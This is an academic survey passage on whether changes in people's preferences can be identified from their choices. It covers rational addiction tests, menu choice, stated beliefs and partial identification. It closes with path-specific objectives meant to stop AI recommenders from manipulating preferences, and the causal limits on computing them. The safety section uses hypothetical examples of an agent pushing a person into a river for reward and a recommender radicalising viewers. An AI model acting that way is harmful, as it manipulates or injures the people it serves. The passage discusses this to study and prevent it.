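Here σ is the person's discount rate, u_cS is how much a larger stock raises the value of another unit of c, and −u_SS is how fast the marginal value of the stock falls as it grows (or, for a harmful good, how fast the marginal harm rises). If u_cS is 1, u_SS is −0.5 and δ is 0.2, the good is addictive only for people whose discount rate exceeds 0.1. Two people with the same u can therefore differ in whether they are prone to addiction.

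The model's most distinctive prediction is that expected future prices affect present consumption. Suppose a smoker plans her daily cigarettes for this month, c₁, and next month, c₂, to maximise

5c₁ + 5c₂ − c₁²/2 − c₂²/2 + 0.5c₁c₂

The last term makes smoking in one month raise the value of smoking in the other. She smokes 10 a day in both months. If she learns that a price rise next month will reduce the second 5 to 2, her best plan is 8 a day now and 6 next month. A myopic smoker who also started at 10 would keep smoking 10 this month and cut down to 7 only when the price rose.

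In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) estimated that a 10% price rise lasting one period reduces smoking by 3% in that period and by about 0.7% in the period before. They estimated that a permanent 10% rise reduces smoking by 4% at first and by 7.5% in the long run.

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, found several problems with this kind of test. It assumes that smokers can predict prices a year ahead, but legislatures passed only 8 of the 160 increases in American state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 that far in advance. The data recorded sales, which can rise before a tax increase because people stock up. When they allowed each state its own trend, the result reversed, and higher taxes next year were associated with more smoking this year.

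They therefore looked at the months between a legislature passing a tax increase and the increase taking effect. They used birth records from 1989 to 1996 to measure how much new mothers smoked. Smoking fell by about 1.8% for each 10% that the tax was going to add to the price, and most of this effect remained when they controlled for state trends. Cigarette sales rose over the same months. In California, sales went from 6.68 packs per person to 8.71 in the month before a large increase. New mothers are not typical smokers, but this is good evidence that at least some smokers look ahead.

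Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the usual test to Canadian data and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive. They showed by simulation that the test easily gives such false positives when consumption changes slowly from year to year.

Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the equation that researchers usually estimate, which explains this year's consumption partly by next year's. Most of the consumption paths that satisfy this equation grow without limit. Using the same Canadian data, Dragone and Raggi instead estimate the model's one stable path, which depends on last year's consumption and on prices, including next year's.

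| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.14 (0.02) |
| Milk | 0.77 | 0.29 (0.17) |
| Eggs | 0.83 | 0.02 (0.05) |
| Oranges | 0.75 | 0.14 (0.12) |

Only cigarettes pass the test, because for the other goods the effect of next year's price is not statistically different from zero. For milk, the estimate is imprecise rather than small. Dragone and Raggi would also accept a positive effect as evidence that people look ahead, since people may stockpile before a price rise. A good that people store and buy out of habit might therefore pass without being addictive in Becker and Murphy's sense.

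None of these tests shows that tastes are constant. A woman who foresees that smoking will give her a taste for cigarettes has the same reason to cut down before a tax increase as one who foresees that it will change her consumption capital. The tests can refute models in which people ignore the later effects of what they consume.

Becker and Murphy anticipate the objection that their theory differs only in language from theories of changing preferences. They reply that in many of those theories different personalities fight for control of a person's behaviour, whereas their addict follows one consistent plan. This distinguishes their theory from those theories, but not from one in which a person foresees her changing tastes and plans for them consistently.

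Becker and Murphy also let other experiences add directly to the stock S, because under their original rule everyone who had never smoked would have a stock of zero. If nobody measures how much each experience adds, the economist regains some of the freedom that the rule had taken away.

### Preferences that adapt to experience

Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) divides consumption capital into personal capital, which comes from a person's own past, and social capital, which comes from the influence of other people. A person's "extended" preferences, which cover both goods and these stocks of capital, stay constant, but her preferences among goods alone can change as the stocks change. This comes close to accepting that tastes change in the everyday sense, though it derives the changing preferences from fixed ones, as Dietrich and List do when they distinguish basic from derived preferences.

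Carl Christian von Weizsäcker let tastes themselves change. Becker and Murphy cite his 1971 work as an example of a myopic model. He later studied adaptive preferences, which favour whatever a person is used to. Suppose a viewer values a documentary at 6 and a clip at 5, plus 2 for whichever she usually watches. She will keep watching clips if she usually watches them (7 against 6), and documentaries if she usually watches those (8 against 5). Two viewers who follow this rule can therefore have opposite tastes that last.

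Von Weizsäcker argued that we can still make some judgements about welfare when preferences are adaptive, because a series of changes that each seem an improvement at the time can't lead back to the start. In this example, the viewer switches voluntarily only if the new option's basic value, before the bonus for familiarity, is more than 2 above the old one's, so each switch raises the basic value of what she watches. If the bonus of 2 went to whatever was unfamiliar, she would switch back and forth for ever. But we can't use this argument to judge whether she is better off with a habit of watching clips or documentaries, since she would not voluntarily leave either.

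### Choosing what to care about

Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, propose a model in which people change their preferences on purpose. Observed choices could prove the model wrong. Each option has attributes, and a person considers only those that are relevant to her. For example, an employer who realises that she has been favouring men may decide to make gender irrelevant to her hiring.

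In this model, the agent's attribute ordering and meta-preference never change. The attribute ordering ranks options by their relevant attributes, and the meta-preference ranks the sets of attributes she might treat as relevant. She can add or drop only attributes she has become aware of, since otherwise she would adopt her favourite set at once and never change it.

Choices can contradict the model in two ways.

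- If the same attributes are relevant in two periods, the employer has to rank the candidates in the same way. Suppose she stops preferring men among experienced candidates but still prefers them among beginners. Gender is still relevant, so if the other relevant attributes are the same too, the model is wrong.
- She can't reverse a decision about an attribute unless something else has changed. If she makes gender irrelevant one year and relevant again the next, the relevance of some other attribute, such as experience, must have changed in between.

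In an early draft, Boissonnet and colleagues explain that without a fixed attribute ordering, an observer could account for any change, so nothing could refute the model. But fixing the ordering excludes some of the clearest cases of changed values. If two programmes differ only in that one is a clip and the other a documentary, the model implies that a viewer who used to prefer documentaries can become indifferent but can't come to prefer clips.

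The draft also describes two kinds of employer who are indifferent between Black and non-Black candidates: one has made race irrelevant on principle, while the other treats it as relevant but thinks it makes no difference. They choose identically until both hear of an affirmative action policy, which may change only the second one's choices. The model leaves out changes in belief, so an employer who stopped valuing experience because she learned that it doesn't predict performance could look as if she had changed her preferences deliberately.

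Boissonnet and colleagues compare their model with one by Douglas Bernheim and others, in which people choose a worldview, and with it how they will value future consumption. People in that model foresee how their preferences will change. Boissonnet and colleagues assume that people don't foresee this, which makes their model easier to test.

### Prediction and welfare

An economist who only wants to predict what people will buy can often assume constant tastes without losing accuracy, because observationally equivalent descriptions make the same predictions. The assumption can also be useful because it makes researchers look for changes in prices, information and skill that they might otherwise miss.

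The choice of description matters when judging whether a change was good for the person. Suppose a music service got the woman to listen for 8 hours a week instead of 4, as her S rose from 1 to 2. The table shows her benefit from each amount of listening, minus the time it takes, measured in hours of other activities.

| Standard | Listening for 4 hours, as before | Listening for 8 hours, as now |
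|---|---|---|
| Her original tastes over hours | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Her present tastes over hours | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Constant tastes over appreciation | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The service made her slightly worse off judged by her original tastes, slightly better off judged by her present ones, and much better off if only her skill changed. Her listening record is consistent with all three rows.

Even the gain of 4 in the last row depends on an assumption that we cannot confirm from her choices. Suppose a trained ear also makes bad music painful, and we subtract 4S from her utility to allow for this. Her gain disappears, but she listens for just as long as before, because she takes her skill as given when she chooses her hours each week.

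Smoking raises a similar problem with more at stake. In Becker and Murphy's theory, smokers have already taken the harm to themselves into account, so the best tax on cigarettes depends only on the harm to others. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to this model and found that smokers would still respond to announced taxes, in a way too similar for the data to distinguish the two models. But with present bias, the best tax also has to cover some of the harm smokers do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at about $30 a pack and calculated that even a modest present bias would raise the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

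## Evidence that can separate the explanations

When economists assume stable tastes, the assumption fills a gap in their data. Other kinds of data can fill part of that gap. An observer can change what happens to a person, let her choose which options to keep open, ask her what she expects, or study how she reaches her decisions. Each method relies on its own assumption and fails to rule out some explanations.

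### Intervening in what a person experiences

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can tell a biased user from an unbiased one from their choices. In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed success probability she doesn't know. She always wants successes. She chooses by Thompson sampling, which means she draws one plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The observer sees her choices but not the outcomes.

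One kind of biased user misperceives outcomes at fixed rates. She takes a success for a success with probability u, and a failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds at rate μ therefore seems to her to succeed at rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose u is 0.8 and v is 0.2.

| Option | True success rate | Rate she perceives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 |
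| B | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 |

In a world where A really succeeds 62% of the time and B 44%, an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs as her is equally likely to pick A first. If both pick the same option, they are equally likely to record a success, so their beliefs remain equally likely to develop in any given way. Biechy and colleagues repeat this step to prove that every sequence of choices has the same probability for both users. No test based on choices alone can therefore do better than chance at telling them apart, and an observer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the user is biased will still think so after a million choices.

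The bias can reverse her choices. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, A seems to succeed 45% of the time and B 60%, so she comes to favour B, the worse option, just as an unbiased user would if B were better. Similarly, if she starts to misperceive outcomes on a certain day, her choices change as an unbiased user's would if the success rates had changed that day.

Biechy and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated users in six settings. Classifiers given only the users' choices identified the biased users with 49.5% to 50.3% accuracy. An observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the users apart, so an observer who sees only choices lacks knowledge of the user's world. Biechy and colleagues suggest that watching many users who share one world might provide some of that knowledge.

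The effect of confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the user always recognises a success, but the more she expects an option to succeed, the less likely she is to notice when it fails. If she expects success with probability m, she notices a failure with probability at most C(1 − m)^p, where C is positive and p is greater than 1. If C is 1 and p is 2, she notices at most 25% of failures when m is 0.5 and at most 1% when m is 0.9. Each failure she mistakes for a success makes her more confident, and so less likely to notice the next one. Under mild conditions on her initial beliefs, she has a positive probability of staying with a worse option forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

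The observer can expose this bias by making an option fail repeatedly. Suppose a user's experience of an option amounts to five successes and one failure, so she expects it to succeed 83% of the time. The observer then makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user now counts 5 successes and 17 failures, expects a success rate of 23%, and tries something else. A user who mistakes every failure for a success counts 21 successes and 1 failure, expects 95%, and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of failures can distinguish the two users if the second user's bias and initial confidence are strong enough, and that the strength of both limits how small the observer can make the error.

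Both simulated versions of the test started from this belief. In one, the observer also forced the user to keep choosing the option, while in the other the user was free to leave.

| Failures the biased user notices at the start | Rounds for 95% accuracy, forced to stay | Rounds for 95% accuracy, free to leave |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 3,600 | 16 | 27 |
| About 1 in 12 | 18 | 34 |
| About 1 in 9 | 24 | Not reached in 600 |

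Letting users leave takes longer but puts unbiased users through fewer forced failures, about 10 instead of 16 in the first row. The proof covers only extreme users. For an error of at most 10% in this setting (with p at 2), it requires a user who at first notices no more than about 1 failure in 400. The simulations show that the test works well beyond that range, but they don't show how biased people are. The researchers have not tested people, but they did try the small language model Qwen3-4B as a user. Even when it was confident, it reported a success after at most 35% of failures.

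The test can fail for a user who misperceives outcomes at fixed rates. If v is 0, she never mistakes a failure for a success, so she records every forced failure just as an unbiased user does, and the observer can't tell the two apart however the failures are timed. In the example with A and B, v is 0.2, so she would mistake about a fifth of the forced failures for successes. After 16 of them she would expect a success rate of about 37%, compared with the unbiased user's 23%. The two users' choices would then differ, but Biechy and colleagues don't calculate by how much. They also leave open which interventions would identify such a user and whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

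An intervention may itself cause the kind of change it is meant to measure, as when a run of bad clips puts a viewer off clips for good. Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 failures in a row would cause frustration and distrust, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice. They recommend low-stakes tests with consent and evidence that the user can verify. Distrust would also distort the result, because a user who suspects the failures are staged has good reason to ignore them, yet the test would classify her as biased.

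### Choosing which options to keep

Observers can also learn from how a person chooses between menus, which are sets of options she will pick from later. The economist David Kreps proposed this in 1979. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) gives the example of a woman who doesn't know whether she will want steak or salad for dinner. She may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only steak. If she were sure she would want steak, the salad would add nothing, so her preference shows that she thinks her taste might vary.

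Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini extended the idea to menus of lotteries. In their model, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σ_s μ(s) × max_{p in A} U_s(p)

Each s is a "subjective state", a taste the woman thinks she may have by dinner time. She gives it probability μ(s), and option p would then be worth U_s(p) to her. The observer infers the possible tastes from her choices between menus, so he doesn't need to list them in advance.

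An observer still can't separate the probabilities from the utilities. Suppose Anna and Beth are each sometimes in the mood for steak and otherwise for salad, and each places no value on the dish she isn't in the mood for.

| | Chance of wanting steak | Worth of steak when wanted | Chance of wanting salad | Worth of salad when wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| Beth | 80% | 2.5 | 20% | 10 |

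Both value a steakhouse at 2, a salad bar at 2 and a restaurant with both dishes at 4. As with the voucher for the boat trip, only the product of probability and utility affects their choices.

What they order later can distinguish them. Anna orders steak on half of her visits to the restaurant with both dishes, and Beth on 80% of hers. Ahn and Sarver prove that menu choices and the frequencies of later choices together fit only one set of probabilities and utilities, apart from the choice of units, if they satisfy two conditions:

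- If adding an option makes a menu better for her, she sometimes chooses that option.
- If she sometimes chooses an option, and not just to break a tie, adding it makes the menu better for her.

A mismatch between what someone would pay to keep an option and whether she later chooses it is also informative. A woman who pays extra for the chance to order salad but never orders one expected a taste that never came. One who would pay nothing for that chance but then orders salad has a taste she did not foresee. An observer could look for unforeseen preference change in the same way. For example, a viewer who would pay nothing to keep clips in her subscription but later picks them 60% of the time failed to anticipate something about her own choices.

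Her ranking of the options can change without a change in her values. A subjective state includes anything that affects how she ranks the options when she chooses, including news about how good the clips are. The observer must also watch many choices from the same menu to measure the frequencies, and the chance of each taste must stay the same throughout. The model also assumes that a larger menu is never worse, which rules out people who would pay to avoid temptation.

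The answer is unique only if we also assume that Anna predicts her own tastes correctly. Suppose she expects to want steak half the time but wants it 80% of the time. Her menu choices and orders are then the same as Beth's, so the observer would conclude that a salad is worth 10 to her when she wants one, although it is worth 4. The two conditions can reveal that she overlooked a taste completely, but not that she misjudged how likely it was.

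Other models separate beliefs from utilities by using events that the observer can see. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) lets the choice between menus depend on such events. For example, hot weather might make a woman more likely to want salad without changing how much she enjoys it when she does. Her choices of restaurant in different weather then help to separate how likely she thinks she is to want salad from how much she would enjoy it. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2014) extends this approach to repeated decisions in which tastes vary over time, and identifies a person's beliefs about her future tastes together with her discount factor. Both methods reveal only the changes that a person anticipates.

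### Asking people what they expect

A more direct way to find out what someone believes is to ask. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that when people are unsure of the outcomes of their choices, economists can learn little from those choices alone and should also ask people for their subjective probabilities.

Manski illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people value fairness. But a selfish proposer may also offer half if she thinks the responder would refuse a smaller share. Manski considers proposers with two possible utility functions and three possible beliefs. The table shows what each would offer out of $100.

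| Chance of acceptance, in the proposer's view | Cares only about her own money | Cares equally about both players' money |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer half. Suppose a proposer who used to offer $25 now offers $50. If she is one of these six types, she was selfish at first and thought that a $25 offer had a 75% chance of acceptance. The observer can ask her what she now thinks that chance is.

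- If she still says 75%, her beliefs have not changed, so she must have come to care about the other player.
- If she says 25%, her beliefs have changed and she is still selfish, since otherwise she would offer $67.
- If she says 33%, her beliefs have changed, but her values may have changed as well, because both kinds of proposer would now offer $50.

So even an honest and accurate answer does not always settle whether her values changed.

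*Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and Van Soest, 2008) collected both beliefs and choices from a large representative sample of Dutch people. The researchers asked proposers in the ultimatum game how likely responders were to accept or refuse different offers, and used the answers to estimate preferences and expectations together. Other participants played the dictator game, in which the responder can't refuse, so fear of refusal can't explain a generous offer. The researchers found that people disliked getting less than the other player, and disliked it more as the gap grew, though at a decreasing rate. Differences in preferences had a large effect on dictators' choices but a smaller effect on proposers' offers, which also depended on what proposers thought responders would accept. The model also predicted behaviour better when it used the stated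 expectations.

The method assumes that people act on the probabilities they report. They may instead construct a number when asked, as they do with prices, and the wording of the question could affect that number. Bellemare and colleagues varied the wording by asking 195 proposers about acceptance and 182 about rejection. Manski suggests letting people give a range of probabilities if they have no precise one in mind.

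The impossibility theorem also applies to stated beliefs, because answering a survey is itself behaviour. The observer still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say.

### Looking at how a person decides

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the steps by which someone reaches a decision may reveal preferences that the decision does not. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Alice has a full house of kings and tens, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. If Bob's cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990. Alice calls, which makes them show their cards, instead of folding, which would end the hand and give Bob the money.

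A poker player may call because she wants to win the money and thinks, from the cards, that she probably will. Or she may call because she is attracted to her opponent, Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and thinks from his confidence that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each.

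| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| How it estimates her chance of winning | From her cards and the cards on the table | From Bob's behaviour |
| When it calls | If the chance is above 50% | If the chance is below 50% |

Someone who could read the program Alice is running could tell which of the two she wants. If her preference reversed from one hand to the next, they could detect it even though she called both times.

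This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might store something else, and a brain has no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the symbol-grounding problem, the question of what connects a symbol inside a system to the thing it stands for. A researcher recording Alice's brain activity would have to establish which activity represented her chance of winning before saying whether she was trying to raise or lower it.

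Even a correctly labelled program leaves some doubt about what a person wants. If Alice calls whenever her chance of winning is below 50%, she may want Bob to win, or she may want the money and have the rule backwards. To decide which, the observer must assume which parts of a decision process express a goal and which are errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she then folded a winning hand, most people would conclude that she wanted him to win. But they would be relying on the normative assumptions that people share.

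### Reporting every explanation that fits

When several explanations fit both the data and the assumptions, an observer can report all of them. This is partial identification, which Lewbel calls set identification. For a quantity such as a change in value, the result is usually a range.

A range can also describe what an experiment cannot detect. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) assigns two preferences to the same type if they lead to the same choices from every menu in the experiment. Suppose an experimenter only asks a viewer to choose among a clip, a documentary and a film. If the viewer's second and third favourites change places, she still makes the same choice, so she remains in the same type and the experiment records no change.

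Preference changes can be even harder to detect in group data. Most data on how often people choose each option fit more than one distribution of preferences, and *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (2021) examines which data sets fit only one. Suppose half of all viewers rank programmes in the order films, clips, news, sport, and the other half in the order clips, films, sport, news. If every viewer then swaps news and sport, the share choosing each programme stays the same for every possible menu, so only records of individual viewers could reveal the change.

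The options people see may also depend on their tastes, as when a video service offers clips mainly to viewers who like them. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) derives the exact set of taste distributions that fit such data. Suppose 40% of viewers can choose between clips and documentaries, 70% of these choose clips, and everyone else sees only documentaries. Between 28% and 88% of all viewers could prefer clips, depending on the tastes of those who had no choice. If the service gives 90% of viewers the choice the next month, and 80% of these choose clips, the range becomes 72% to 82%. This lies within the first range, so an observer can't tell whether the share of viewers who prefer clips rose, fell or stayed the same. If the service had assigned menus at random, the observer could conclude that the share rose from about 70% to 80%. More generally, *Identifying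 Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) shows that restrictions on how menus arise never widen the set of preferences that fit the data and sometimes narrow it.

The same approach can bound a change in one person's values. Suppose a documentary is still worth 2 to the viewer whose clip rate rose from 30% to 60%, and a bad clip is worth 0. If beta is 1, the expected worth of a clip to her rose from 1.15 to 2.41. This is her estimate of the chance that a clip is good, multiplied by what a good clip is worth to her. Suppose surveys put her estimate of that chance at 35–45% in the first month and 50–70% in the third. In that case, a good clip was worth between 2.6 and 3.3 to her in the first month and between 3.4 and 4.8 in the third.

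| What the observer assumes | Possible change in the worth of a good clip |
|---|---|
| beta is 1, and her beliefs could be anything | Any rise or fall |
| beta is 1, and her beliefs lie in the surveyed ranges | +0.1 to +2.2 |
| The same, but her later belief could be as high as 80% | −0.3 to +2.2 |
| Beliefs in the surveyed ranges, and beta is constant but could be anything from 0.5 to 2 | −1.4 to +4.9 |

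Under the assumptions in the second row, her values must have changed, but the size of the change is uncertain. Under those in the third row, her values could again have stayed constant. The last range is too wide to be very useful. The calculation already treats her clip rates as exact, so narrowing the range would require a better estimate of beta, perhaps from how she responds to prices.

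## Whether the causal structure behind path-specific objectives can be learned

If data can only narrow a change in someone's values to a range, it is hard to train an AI system to leave those values alone. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to do this without deciding which preferences are good or penalising every change in them. Their objective excludes any reward the system gains by changing people's preferences. But the designer needs causal knowledge to identify that reward, and data can't supply all of that knowledge.

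### Scoring actions as if preferences had followed their default course

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A part is delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. For a video service, Z would be the viewers' preferences, and S might include what they watch and how often they visit.

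The score of a candidate action a is

Score(a) = U_π(a, Z_ā)

Here U is the total reward, π is the policy the designer expects the system to follow afterwards, ā is a default action, and Z_ā is the course Z would have taken if the system had chosen ā. The score therefore combines the effects of a on everything else with the preferences people would have had under ā. Strictly, a path-specific effect is a difference, so we should also subtract the reward for ā, but that amount is the same for every candidate action and doesn't affect which one is best.

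In a causal diagram, this means cutting every arrow into Z from the system's actions and from S. A system has an incentive to control Z only if some path of arrows leads from its action through Z to its reward, and the cut removes every such path.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person blocks the short way. An ordinary agent pushes her into the river and gets a reward of 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent scores the short way as if she were still standing there, so it goes the long way round for a reward of 1. If she falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

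The objective does not stop the system from changing Z as a side effect. If the videos that most interest a viewer would also radicalise her, a system that recommends them only because they interest her will still radicalise her. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim safety only where Z is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to harm it. They consider stability hard to prove.

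To compute the score, the designer has to know which variable is Z, which arrows connect it to the rest of the diagram, and what value it would have had under the default action. Even if he could observe preferences directly and knew every arrow, he might still be unable to find that value.

### The recanting witness

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step. They cite a theorem from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) but reverse its condition. They write that an effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* variable W with certain paths running through it, whereas Avin and colleagues prove that the effect is unidentifiable if there *is* such a variable.

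In the correct version, the action affects W along an uncut path, and W affects the outcome along one path that is cut and another that is not. If no variable meets this description, and no hidden cause affects more than one variable in the model, experiments can identify the effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the criterion the same way. The slip doesn't undermine Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion. Their example of such a variable is the robust state after the first action, which supports their conclusion only under the correct version.

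Avin and colleagues call W a recanting witness because it takes the value it would have under action a along one path and the value it would have under ā along the other. One of their examples is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics doctors prescribe for it. Experiments therefore can't identify how AZT would affect survival if patients received the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. Experiments can identify the corresponding effect for painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

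For the video service, the witness is what a viewer watches tonight. It affects tomorrow's reward both directly, for example because she is halfway through a series, and by shaping her tastes. The objective cuts only the path through her tastes. There is no witness if the service acts once and collects its reward before her viewing can shape her tastes.

### Two explanations that no experiment can separate

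A simple example shows the problem. Suppose the service can keep its old layout, which is the default, or switch to a new one. Under either layout, a viewer is equally likely to start a comedy or a crime series. Let S be the genre she starts. By the next evening she prefers that genre, so her preference, Z, equals S. The service then plays the next episode and gets a reward of 1 if its genre matches Z.

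To score the new layout, the designer has to compare the series a viewer would start under it with the taste that viewer would acquire under the old one. The score is 1 if every viewer would start the same genre under both layouts, because the series then always matches the taste, and 0 if every viewer would start opposite genres, because it then never does.

Every experiment gives the same data in both cases. If the designer assigns layouts at random, half of each group starts a comedy, every viewer comes to like the genre she started, and the reward is always 1. If he chooses the genre for her, she comes to like that genre. If he could also set her taste directly, the reward would be 1 whenever her taste matched the genre. But he can never see what the same viewer would have started on the same evening under the other layout.

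The difference can determine what the system does. Suppose the new layout also brings an extra reward of 0.4 because people visit more often. The old layout scores 1, since her viewing and her taste then both come from the default action.

| Genres a viewer would start under the two layouts | Score of new layout | Score of old layout | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1.4 | 1 | New |
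| Unrelated | 0.9 | 1 | Old |
| Always opposite | 0.4 | 1 | Old |

Avin and colleagues use a similar pair of models in their proof. In one, a variable always responds in opposite ways to two treatments, while in the other it responds the same way to both two-thirds of the time. The models give the same results in every experiment, but a path-specific probability is 1 in the first and 5/6 in the second. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still treats effects with a recanting witness as generally unidentifiable without stronger assumptions.

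### Cross-world independence and its rivals

The middle row of the table follows from an assumption called cross-world independence. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain its role in medical research, where it helps to separate the direct effect of a treatment from its effect through some intermediate variable. In the notation used here, it says that U(a, z), the reward under action a if preferences were set to z, is statistically independent of Z_ā. The expected score is then

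Σ_z P(Z_ā = z) × E[U(a, z)]

An experimenter who could set preferences could measure every term. In the coin example, without the extra 0.4, the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

This is right only if knowing what a viewer would start under the old layout doesn't help predict what she would start under the new one. That is hard to believe if she was already in the mood for a comedy.

Statisticians disagree about whether to make such assumptions. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) contrasts two standard causal models. Judea Pearl's model assumes that independent random influences act on each variable, which in simple cases implies cross-world independence. James Robins's model restricts only what happens within a single world, so it doesn't imply cross-world independence. Even Pearl's model doesn't imply it when there is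 a recanting witness. Andrews and Didelez explain that the same random influences act on the witness under both actions, so its two possible values are generally related.

*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that researchers can neither enforce cross-world independence in an experiment nor refute it with data, because nobody can observe the same person under two conflicting actions. According to Andrews and Didelez, a test would require researchers to observe a person under one condition, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe her under the other. With preferences, that would mean undoing the change in taste that the designer is worried about.

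Physical experiments can sample some counterfactual distributions. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes which ones, and *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) studies what can be identified or bounded with such samples. But the coin example requires the joint outcome of two different actions for the same person. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) reports that experiments do not identify this without further assumptions, and *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classifies a quantity of this kind as one that no trial can measure.

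One such further assumption is monotonicity, which rules out changes in one direction. Suppose the new layout never leads anyone to start a crime series who would otherwise have started a comedy. Half of all viewers start comedies under each layout, so nobody can switch in the other direction either. Each viewer therefore starts the same genre under both layouts, and the system chooses the new one. Under cross-world independence, it would have kept the old one. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a way to separate choices of this kind, which it calls "arbitrary and unfalsifiable", from the claims that experiments can usually test.

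Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer can assume independence in a simulated environment. But the answer then depends on how the designer programs the randomness. If the simulator uses the same random number for a viewer under both layouts, she starts the same genre both times. If it draws a new number each time, her two choices are independent. Both programs reproduce all the experimental data, but the new layout scores 1.4 in one and 0.9 on average in the other.

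### Bounds

A designer can calculate the range of scores that fit the data instead of choosing one of these assumptions. In the coin example this doesn't help, since the new layout could score anything from 0.4 to 1.4. Less evenly balanced choices give a narrower range. Suppose 90% of viewers start a comedy under the old layout and 80% under the new one. Then between 70% and 90% would start the same genre under both. With the extra reward of 0.4, the new layout scores between 1.1 and 1.3, always above the old layout's 1. If the extra reward were only 0.2, the range would be 0.9 to 1.1, and the designer couldn't tell which layout was better.

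Over many steps, the ranges of possible counterfactual probabilities tend to become too wide to be useful. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for these ranges across all causal models that fit a decision process. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the formulas to processes whose ordinary probabilities are also uncertain. They report that, without further assumptions, the bounds are often loose or run from 0 to 1, and that this looseness compounds from one step to the next.

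They narrow the bounds by assuming, among other things, counterfactual stability: a different action would have changed the outcome only if it made some other outcome more likely relative to the original one. The two layouts give the same odds, so under this assumption every viewer starts the same genre with either layout. The assumption may be reasonable, but the data do not support it over the alternatives.

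Even effects over a single time step depend on an untestable assumption. Farquhar and colleagues build this assumption into their model by defining the random influences on different variables as independent. Andrews and Didelez give a hypothetical example in which the assumption fails but ordinary checks for confounding would not detect the problem. A gene slows people's walking only if they have not had knee replacement surgery, and worsens their scars only if they have. The gene therefore links how fast a person would walk without surgery to her quality of life with it. A viewer's suggestibility could violate the assumption in the same way if it affected her tastes only under one action and her clicks only under another.

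Suppose that 60% of viewers would like clips under the default action. Under the candidate action, viewers who like clips click 70% of the time and the others 40%. With cross-world independence, the score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 58%. Without that assumption, the bounds that Andrews and Didelez present for this kind of problem allow any score from 30% to 100%.

### Finding preferences in the causal diagram

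So far we have assumed that the designer knows which variable represents preferences and how it is connected to everything else. In practice, he would have to learn this from records of recommendations and choices, which do not include preferences.

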